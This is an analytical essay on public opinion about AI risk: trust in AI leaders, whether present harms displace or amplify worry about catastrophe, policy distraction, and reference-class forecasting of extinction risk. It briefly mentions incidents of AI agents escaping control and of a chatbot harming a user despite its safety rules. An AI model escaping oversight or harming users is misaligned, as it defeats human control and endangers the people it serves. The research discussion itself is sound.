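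Surveys of trust suggest that a warning's source would matter. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 3% had a lot. In a national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, people also viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted that AI scientists were prudent.

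Most people who distrust AI leaders do not seem to dismiss their warnings, although people who distrust climate scientists often do. In the Politico poll taken two weeks earlier, only 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. Even if all of them were among the 74% who distrust the leaders, that would leave 48% of Americans who distrust the leaders but don't think the warnings are a stunt (74 − 26). The true figure is uncertain, because the two polls used different samples and some people in the Politico poll may have had no opinion.

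This combination makes sense if people distrust the leaders' judgment or motives more than their honesty about danger. Someone can believe a factory owner who says the boiler may explode and, for that reason, not want him in charge of it. The companies' warnings may thus persuade people that AI is dangerous without persuading them of the companies' other claim, that they are the right ones to build it.

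## Do visible AI harms strengthen or displace concern about catastrophe?

When chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, nobody could name a person whom CFCs had harmed. People who warn about an AI catastrophe can point to smaller, visible harms that AI already causes. Scammers have cloned children's voices to ask their parents for money. In early 2026 several countries were investigating the social network X because people had used its AI, Grok, to make realistic fake sexual images of real people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

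Some present harms are harder to see. If a biased hiring program rejects an applicant, the applicant will rarely learn why, and an employer who cuts jobs may attribute to AI a decision they would have made anyway. Still, people worry about such harms a great deal. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey of 403 Americans on 16 concerns about AI. Misinformation, including deepfakes, ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job losses. Superintelligence ranked lower.

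### What would displacement and amplification look like?

According to the displacement hypothesis, growing concern about present harms makes people less concerned about catastrophe. One possible reason is that each person can only worry so much, an idea known as the finite pool of worry. Another is that political attention is limited, since a newspaper has only one front page and a parliament only so many sitting days.

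According to the amplification hypothesis, present harms make people more concerned about catastrophe, usually because harm from one use of AI lowers their trust in all of it. Similarly, a recall of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, a Swiss cheese, cut sales for every producer.

If people reason carefully, some harms should increase their concern more than others. A chatbot that harms a vulnerable user despite its makers' safety rules is some evidence that developers can't fully control what they build. A voice-cloning scam shows how easily people can misuse AI, but it isn't evidence that developers lack control, because the software does what the scammer wants.

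Surveys taken at a single time cannot show whether concern about visible harms strengthens or displaces concern about catastrophe. Suppose Ana has ten units of worry and Ben has four, and each divides them equally between AI fraud and AI catastrophe. Ana scores 5 on both and Ben scores 2 on both, so a pollster would find that people who worry more about one also worry more about the other. But if a news story shifted one unit of Ana's worry from catastrophe to fraud, her catastrophe score would fall from 5 to 4. To detect displacement, researchers have to change one concern and measure the effect on the other, or follow the same people over time.

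### Do people have a finite pool of worry?

Weber took the idea of a limited capacity for worry from a 1991 paper by Linville and Fischer and, with Hansen and Marx, tested it on Argentine farmers. The farmers made planting decisions in two scenarios and rated four worries from 0 to 10. When the second scenario added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season, they became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47).

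This is fairly direct evidence of displacement, but the rating scale may have contributed to the effect. A farmer who has just given the weather a 9 may rate politics lower to show that the weather matters more now, even if he is no less worried about politics than before.

COVID-19 was a much larger test because it gave almost everyone a new worry at once. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their answers did not change significantly on three of four measures of how serious climate change was. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger future threat to the world than COVID-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

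The pandemic did reduce how much people talked about the climate. Evensen's team found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020, a drop of 56%. Extra tweets about COVID-19 don't fully explain the drop. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total, so adding them to an unchanged stream would have lowered the climate share only to about 0.143%. People seem to have tweeted less about the climate while still thinking it serious.

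*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, 2023) found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The paper concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention but that there was limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), reported that when a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. This is better evidence than a comparison between different people, because it cannot result from some people being more anxious than others.

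Other results are mixed. The table draws mainly on the review of earlier research in *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025).

| New threat | What happened to other concerns | Supports a finite pool of worry? |
|---|---|---|
| Recession after 2008, UK and US | Concern about climate change seemed to fall | Yes |
| Earthquake and nuclear disaster, Japan, 2011 | Concern about some other threats fell | Yes |
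| COVID-19, Norway | Concern about climate change fell slightly | Weakly |
| COVID-19, several European countries | Concern about climate change rose | No |

Błaszczyk and Dyczek studied a more extreme case, wartime Ukraine, using a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. More than half said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49% were rather or very worried about suffering from climate-related weather within three years. According to Re.Climate's *Finding Hope in a Time of Crisis*, the findings challenge the finite pool of worry hypothesis. But the researchers interviewed people only once, during the war, so they could not tell how worried those people had been before it.

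The evidence therefore better supports the idea that people have limited attention than the idea that they have limited worry. A new threat mainly reduces the salience of an old one and has much less effect on how concerned people say they are.

AI may differ from these cases because its present harms and the feared catastrophe come from the same technology. Worry about one should therefore be less likely to displace worry about the other, since a general fear of AI can include both. But the two may compete more for political attention, because the same journalists, officials and funders usually deal with both.

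### Does talk of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

The best experiments on AI test the reverse effect, whether warnings of catastrophe displace concern about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans.

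Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential risks from AI, another only about its immediate risks, and the third only about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risks differed from those of the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many makes it more likely that some effects will appear by chance. The adjusted p-value accounts for this, and a difference is usually considered statistically significant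 if the value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
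| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The only result that points to displacement is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses statistical significance. The third experiment found a rise instead. Based on the published figures, its margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect probably lies between −0.2 and +0.4. A large displacement effect is therefore unlikely, but a very small one is possible.

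In the first experiment, reading only about existential risks also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by about two thirds as much as it raised their ratings for existential harm. This hints that concern about existential risks strengthens concern about immediate harm, but the effect was weaker in the third experiment, so it may not be real.

All groups took immediate risks seriously. In the third experiment, people rated them as much more likely than existential risks, though about equal in impact. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate should not be "either-or".

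The experiments have two main weaknesses as a test of displacement. Participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, while a real news story can last for weeks. The rating scales also let participants rate every risk highly, without having to choose between them. Rankings would be a stricter test. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two experiments, but their main analysis of distraction uses the ratings.

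### Do present harms change how people see catastrophe?

Hoes and Gilardi's data could also show whether news of present harms raises or lowers concern about catastrophe. One group read only about present harms, and everyone in the third experiment rated existential risks, so that group's ratings can be compared with the control group's. Their article gives no estimate for this comparison, but the data are public, so other researchers could calculate it.

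Trends over time provide less direct evidence. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 52% in June 2026. Worry about job losses, a present harm, kept rising while general unease stayed level.

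*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a similar pattern for catastrophe. By late 2025, some polls showed growing concern about job losses and deepfakes, while the share of people concerned about losing control of AI remained at about 60% in various polls. That share should have fallen if present harms strongly displaced concern about catastrophe, or risen if they strongly amplified it. But many other things happened over the same period, including widely reported warnings from AI developers, and opposite effects may have cancelled out.

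Visible harm seems to draw attention to AI policy. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and the first international summit on AI safety. They rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. However, search figures like these usually show interest relative to its highest point, so one large peak can make earlier interest look negligible. Someone who searches for "AI regulation" after reading about a teenager's death also probably wants protection for children rather than limits on superintelligence.

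The same paper's message test, in which existential risk came last, cannot show displacement either. In each round, participants saw four of 18 messages and chose the most and least compelling, so the test measured only how compelling the messages were relative to each other. Existential risk could have come last even if every participant was very worried about it.

A single incident may matter more if it resembles the feared catastrophe. Participants in the Engagious focus groups took catastrophic risks more seriously after hearing about OpenAI's escaped agents, which is weak evidence that failures of control increase concern more than fraud does.

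A Pew survey from August 2024 gives some reason to doubt the idea that amplification works through trust. Rafe and colleagues measured how closely 5,255 Americans' answers were related, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Concerns about six harms, including bias, impersonation and job losses, were moderately related to one another (0.33 to 0.45). Trusting AI to make important decisions was only weakly related to each of the six (0.13 to 0.18). If concern spread from one harm to another mainly through lost trust, we might expect a closer link. But the trust question offered only three answers and the harm questions offered five, which may account for part of the difference.

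#### Do the same people hold both worries?

Rafe's team sorted the people in the Pew survey into four groups, which differed mainly in how worried they were overall. The largest group, 43% of the sample, mostly answered "very concerned" about all six harms. The survey had no question about catastrophe, so it shows only that people who worry about one present harm tend to worry about the others.

Travis M.'s survey did include superintelligence and weaponised drones. Every pair of its 16 concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, whereas the Argentine farmers' worries about politics and climate had a negative correlation of almost the same size. This rules out a simple version of displacement in which people worry about either scams or superintelligence, but displacement could still happen within each person, as the example of Ana and Ben shows. Some people may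 also choose high numbers on every scale, which would also produce positive correlations.

In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Both options concern harm to humanity, so the result does not show a preference for present dangers over future ones. The first option would include a terrorist using AI to start a pandemic, for example. The question also forced people to choose, so those who chose human misuse may also have worried about other dangers. In the same sample, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 25% must have had that concern while worrying more about human misuse than autonomous agents (73 + 52 − 100 = 25).

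Concern about catastrophe can also grow without any visible harm. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion lasting about an hour. Their average estimate of existential risk rose by only 6 percentage points. The median rose by 20 because the survey used broad ranges, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The organisers did not ask about fraud, jobs or bias, so we can't tell whether the audience became less worried about those. A useful repeat would add such questions and invite a second audience to a talk about present harms.

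### Does talk of catastrophe divert policy and funding?

Critics of existential-risk warnings often worry more about the warnings' effect on governments than on public opinion. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that a focus on extinction in the distant future may prevent society from dealing with AI's present dangers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it also said nobody could rule out catastrophic risks. The article itself adds that the focus on extinction reflects the fears of wealthy countries, while people in poorer ones already suffer from disinformation.

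*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly leads to effects such as more hype and investment in AI, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions several of these steps. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in investment and may also have caused the talk of existential risk, and that more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with bias or fraud. It treats as more plausible the claim that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and proposing to regulate themselves.

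Others reject the choice between concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could weaken a country's response to a pandemic. In that case, money spent on reducing disinformation would also reduce the larger risk.

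This is a good reply to people who treat the two as unrelated, but money and time are still limited. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide whether they should examine hiring software or test new models for dangerous abilities.

Two forum posts, *Attention on existential risk from AI* and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, argue that concern about existential risk has not generally come at the expense of attention to present harms. The second relies on Hoes and Gilardi's result. But their experiments measured what individuals thought, and a government can neglect a problem that its citizens still worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández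 and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

Research on other hazards suggests that one concern is more likely to displace another from public and political agendas than from people's minds. During the pandemic, people kept worrying about the climate but talked about it much less, and politicians respond partly to what people talk about. In a survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues, cited by Błaszczyk and Dyczek, Europeans supported climate policies less when a message mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression alongside the climate than when it mentioned only the climate. The mixed message may have been less persuasive because it contained less about the climate, but a minister who has to present several crises at once faces the same problem.

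To judge whether an agenda effect is harmful, we have to distinguish an issue's share of attention from the amount it gets. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends ten hours a year on AI, eight on present harms and two on catastrophe. After a public warning about extinction, it spends fifteen hours, nine on present harms and six on catastrophe. The share for present harms has fallen from 80% to 60%, but they get one more hour than before. A critic of the warning could truthfully cite the smaller share, and a defender could cite the extra hour. If the total had stayed at ten hours, the same shift in shares would have left present harms with six hours, two fewer than before.

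Visible harms could displace work on catastrophe in the same way. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends campaigning about jobs and children, on the theory that this will build public demand for rules that also reduce larger risks. Whether it does so depends on which rules politicians adopt. A law that made chatbot companies check users' ages would protect some children but would not stop an AI agent from attacking computer systems. If the law required independent testing before release, inspectors could check the same model for harmful advice to teenagers and for the ability to carry out a cyberattack.

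## What would a match with the profile show about the size of the risk?

People on both sides of the debate about AI use older hazards as evidence of how large the danger is. Those who are worried compare AI with hazards that the public neglected:

1. AI resembles climate change, ozone depletion, antimicrobial resistance and pandemics.
2. Specialists were more alarmed than the public about those hazards, and the specialists were right.
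3. A hazard that resembles them will probably turn out the same way.
4. Specialists who are alarmed about AI are therefore probably right, and the public's calm is no comfort.

Those who are not worried compare AI with technologies that the public feared too much:

1. AI resembles nuclear power and GM food.
2. Alarm about those technologies exceeded the danger.
3. A technology that resembles them will probably turn out the same way.
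4. We should therefore discount alarm about AI.

Will Petillo gives a version of the neglected-hazards argument in the forum post *Memetic Judo #1*. He lists four predicted disasters that many relevant experts took seriously, and acknowledges that he wrote the list from memory. He counts mass starvation from population growth as a false alarm, and ozone depletion, climate change and nuclear war as real threats that people have so far averted or reduced. He concludes that we should assume by default that the danger from AI is real too.

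Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from a similar list. It describes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as predicted disasters that have not destroyed civilisation, and presents AI as the latest in the series. But it accepts that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

### Are the premises true?

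AI risk partly resembles both groups. An AI catastrophe could be sudden and deadly, like the nuclear accidents people dread, but the argument for expecting one came mainly from specialists, as the argument about ozone depletion did. The two comparisons support opposite conclusions about the size of the risk, so people can choose whichever one suits what they already believe.

Specialists were right that CFCs destroy ozone and that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they were less reliable about the size of the harm. The EPA raised its forecast of skin cancer deaths from ozone loss many times over, and British officials greatly underestimated the threat from new diseases like COVID-19. So even a perfect record of identifying real dangers would not show that specialists can estimate how large a danger is.

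The feared-technologies argument has a different weakness, which is that it gives no reason to discount a warning from specialists. Most specialists were calm about nuclear power and GM food when the public was alarmed, so their evidence was a reason to discount the alarm. The same reasoning could justify discounting the public's fear of AI where specialists know better.

Writers also disagree about which alarms were overstated. Palladium says the alarm over global warming was, while Petillo thinks the danger would probably have been real if nobody had acted. They are judging different predictions. Palladium expects warming to cause moderate problems, but rejects the idea that it will make the planet uninhabitable, which it blames on activists, reporters and novelists.

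In an older example from Palladium, the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin predicted in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Civilisation survived, but bombers devastated cities, and Palladium estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population. Dismissing Baldwin's prediction and not preparing for bombing would have been a worse mistake than his.

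### Why remembered warnings are a biased sample

Climate change, ozone depletion, antimicrobial resistance and pandemics are on the usual list because the warnings about them held up. Using them to judge how often specialists' warnings are right is like estimating how many new restaurants succeed by visiting only those that have lasted ten years. Researchers call this mistake "selection on the outcome".

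A fair sample would also include warnings like these:

- In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted famines that never happened, and Human Progress likens Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about AI to his.
- Paul Berg said in 2007 that the biologists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 had "overestimated the risks", according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.
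- In 1976 American health officials feared a swine flu epidemic and had 40 million people vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, as Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, recount.

Ideally, researchers would list every prominent specialist warning from a given period before checking what happened. They would also need a rule for how to count warnings that people acted on. For example, governments restricted CFCs, so nobody will observe the worst of the harm that chemists predicted.

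Two reviews of past alarms reached almost opposite results. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found that only four met their definition of one. About a third were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the share of false alarms would rise from about 5% to about 38%.

The study also defined false alarms narrowly, counting only those that a government had acted on. This excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real".

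In *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) told a committee of the US Congress that they had found 26 past alarms similar to global warming and that none of the forecasts had been correct. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011) explains that 26 of the 71 comparisons people had proposed met the criteria. Those 26 included asbestos and lung disease, lead in petrol, and CFCs and the ozone hole, all of which most scientists consider real dangers.

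The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked two of the 26 that he knew about. For one of them, radon, Armstrong and Green had coded the forecast as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon in houses saves lives. Gelman also doubted that radon, whose possible harm is limited, was a good comparison for climate change.

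Hansen and Tickner classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States, while Armstrong and colleagues counted it among the incorrect forecasts. A fair sample would therefore need judges with no stake in the conclusion, as well as a complete list.

### How much should a match change an estimate?

Suppose that we had a fair sample of specialist alarms and knew which had the profile. Finding the profile would change the odds that an alarm is justified just as a warning changes the odds that a speaker is sincere. We multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

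likelihood ratio = P(profile, if the alarm is vindicated) ÷ P(profile, if the alarm is overstated)

If the ratio is 1, the profile is equally common in both groups and finding it tells us nothing.

In an invented example, 80% of vindicated alarms and 60% of overstated ones have the profile, so the ratio is 1.33. Someone who gives an alarm a 20% chance of being justified starts with odds of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8). Finding the profile raises the odds to 0.33, a probability of 25%. If only 20% of overstated alarms had the profile, the ratio would be 4 and the probability would rise to 50%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 alarms, 200 of them vindicated.

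| | Profile in 60% of overstated alarms | Profile in 20% of overstated alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vindicated alarms with the profile | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Overstated alarms with the profile | 480 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.33 | 4 |
| Share of alarms with the profile that are vindicated | 160 of 640, or 25% | 160 of 320, or 50% |

How much a match shows about the size of the risk depends heavily on what share of overstated alarms also fit the profile, and a list of vindicated warnings leaves those alarms out. GM food suggests that the share is not close to zero. It fit most of the profile, at least in the United States, but the fear that it was unsafe to eat was overstated.

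We also have very few cases. Suppose the 80% and 60% came from five vindicated alarms, four of which fit the profile, and five overstated ones, three of which fit it. If we decided that one more overstated alarm fit the profile, the ratio would fall to 1 and our estimate would stay at 20%. If we decided that one fewer did, the ratio would rise to 2 and our estimate to 33%. Experts could easily disagree about one case, since even the four usual hazards fit the profile only loosely.

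Choosing the features after looking at the cases makes the problem worse, because any four hazards will have something in common. Suppose someone considers 20 unrelated features, each found in half of all hazards. The chance that four given hazards all have a particular feature is 1 in 16 (0.5⁴), so the chance that they share at least one of the 20 by luck is 72% (1 − (15/16)²⁰). In a better test, researchers would choose the features in advance, and people who did not know the outcomes would score a new set of hazards on them.

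### Which past events should AI be compared with?

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of past events similar to the one they want to predict. An insurer, for example, estimates how likely a driver is to crash by looking at similar drivers. But *Multitudinous outside views*, a forum post, points out that choosing the class requires some idea of which events are similar. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which past events it resembles.

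In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used many reference classes to make starting estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Three of his classes show why the range is so wide.

| Reference class | Weighted average probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Species that met a much more intelligent species | 6.69% |
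| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

The estimated chance that the next threatening invention will cause human extinction depends on how many such inventions one counts. None has done so yet, so Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical method that avoids an estimate of zero. After n inventions without an extinction, the method gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) for the next one. This is about 6% after seven inventions and 0.6% after 81. The absence of past extinctions is also less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would have survived to observe one.

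Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering comparisons that favour its own view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows what someone must believe to reach a high or low estimate. People who think AI will be to humans as humans were to large animals should worry more than people who think it will be one more invention. The exercise is useful for clarifying the disagreement, but it doesn't settle it.

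AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the stricter view that none of these classes contains information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that they therefore cannot justify a probability for governments to act on.

Even a good reference class can mislead. Officials took swine flu so seriously in 1976 partly because, as far as they knew, every earlier new strain of influenza had caused a major epidemic.

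### What can specialists know about an unprecedented hazard?

Scientists could check the warnings about ozone loss by measuring how much ozone had disappeared. Microbiologists can expose bacteria to a drug and count how many samples survive. Those measurements could have proved the warnings wrong, which is a good reason to trust the specialists who gave them. AI has never caused a catastrophe, so there is no comparable rate to measure. Researchers can test how current models behave, but they have to guess how well the results apply to more powerful ones.

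Experts can sometimes judge a risk that has no past cases. During the Second World War, some physicists building the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could test this safely, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate that it was extremely unlikely. In 1999, when people feared that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. AI Impacts describes both cases and notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction.

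*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a forum post, suggests that a doctor can read a medical scan much better than a child can, but may be no better at predicting the apocalypse. AI specialists do have some relevant knowledge, since they are better placed than most people to judge what models will be able to do in two years, or whether a safety method works. But they have much less of an advantage in judging how governments, companies and armies will respond, which a forecast of catastrophe also depends on.

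It is also unclear which specialists to trust. Field found that AI experts tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people might not be able to control. Those who saw it as a tool knew less about AI safety, but the most worried experts knew slightly less about standard machine learning methods. Laypeople can defer to climate scientists when those scientists broadly agree, but deferring to specialists on AI risk means choosing a side, because informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

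Debate has not narrowed the disagreement much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during the 2022 tournament, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. Forecasters who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so part of the disagreement may come from different views of how dangerous the world is in general.

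Forecasting records are little help in deciding whose estimate of the risk to trust, because ordinary records barely measure accuracy on very rare events. AI as Normal Technology describes two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first always reports it, while the second never gives a figure below 1%. The second could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

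In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, forecasting researchers accept that accuracy falls quickly the further ahead people forecast, but they expect people who update their beliefs well over short periods to be useful anyway. That seems right for many policy decisions. But short-term accuracy may not soon show who is right about extinction, because the tournament's most and least worried forecasters largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 nearer-term indicators.

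### Can we explain the alarm away?

A debunking argument tries to explain why people hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true. Palladium suggests that many people are deeply convinced that large-scale industry ought to end the world, so they find a new reason whenever an old prediction fails. AI as Normal Technology gives a more specific explanation. It says that people often enter AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and that this belief also makes it reasonable to think AI could do enormous harm. It adds that giving a high probability of disaster has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community.

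These explanations are plausible, but they can only weaken the evidence that alarm provides. Suppose that AI safety researchers would have a 90% chance of being alarmed if the danger were large, and an 80% chance if it were small, because worried people choose the field. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so their alarm raises a 20% prior probability of large danger to only 22%. Explaining the alarm in this way makes it weaker evidence of danger, but does not provide evidence that AI is safe.

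Bias can also make people calm about a risk. Most of the AI experts in Pew's survey expected to benefit personally from AI, which gives them a reason to hope that it is safe. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that people may have one bias towards worrying too much and another towards ignoring problems that are frightening or expensive to fix. Pointing to one of these biases therefore doesn't show that it outweighs the other.

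Some arguments avoid these difficulties by considering AI directly. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A person could reject either premise without deciding whether AI is more like CFCs or GM food. The investor Marc Andreessen, as *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his view, argues that fears of AI destroying humanity are untestable and also contradictory, because they depend on a machine being capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. The charge of contradiction is weak, since a very capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal very well.

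### What can the comparison refute?

The comparison with neglected hazards is much more useful against a sweeping claim. *The doomers were right* (algon33) describes the claim that prophets of doom have always had unfounded fears of new technologies, including television, coffee shops, textile machines and books, so we should be very wary of anyone who wants to stop the latest one. RealClimate (2014), a blog by climate scientists, says the proper use of an analogy is usually to refute such general claims. If a form of reasoning gives a false answer in one case, it cannot be reliable in every case. Someone who argued in 1974 that fears of new technology are always exaggerated would have dismissed the warning about CFCs.

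The reply does not depend on the profile. Asbestos and leaded petrol refute the claim just as well no matter who worried about them first, but pandemics do not, because most have nothing to do with new technology.

Alexander criticises the coffee comparison for treating one mistaken fear as evidence about AI, but he notes that people who worry about AI sometimes argue in the same way. Stuart Russell, for example, often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible. It refutes anyone who is completely certain that superintelligent AI cannot exist, but few people are that certain.

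A more careful sceptic would say that fears of new technology are *usually* exaggerated. CFCs, asbestos and leaded petrol do not refute that, because they could be exceptions. Testing the claim would require a fair sample of past warnings, which nobody has yet assembled. Even if the claim were true, it would justify only a low starting estimate of the risk from AI, which evidence about AI itself could then raise or lower.
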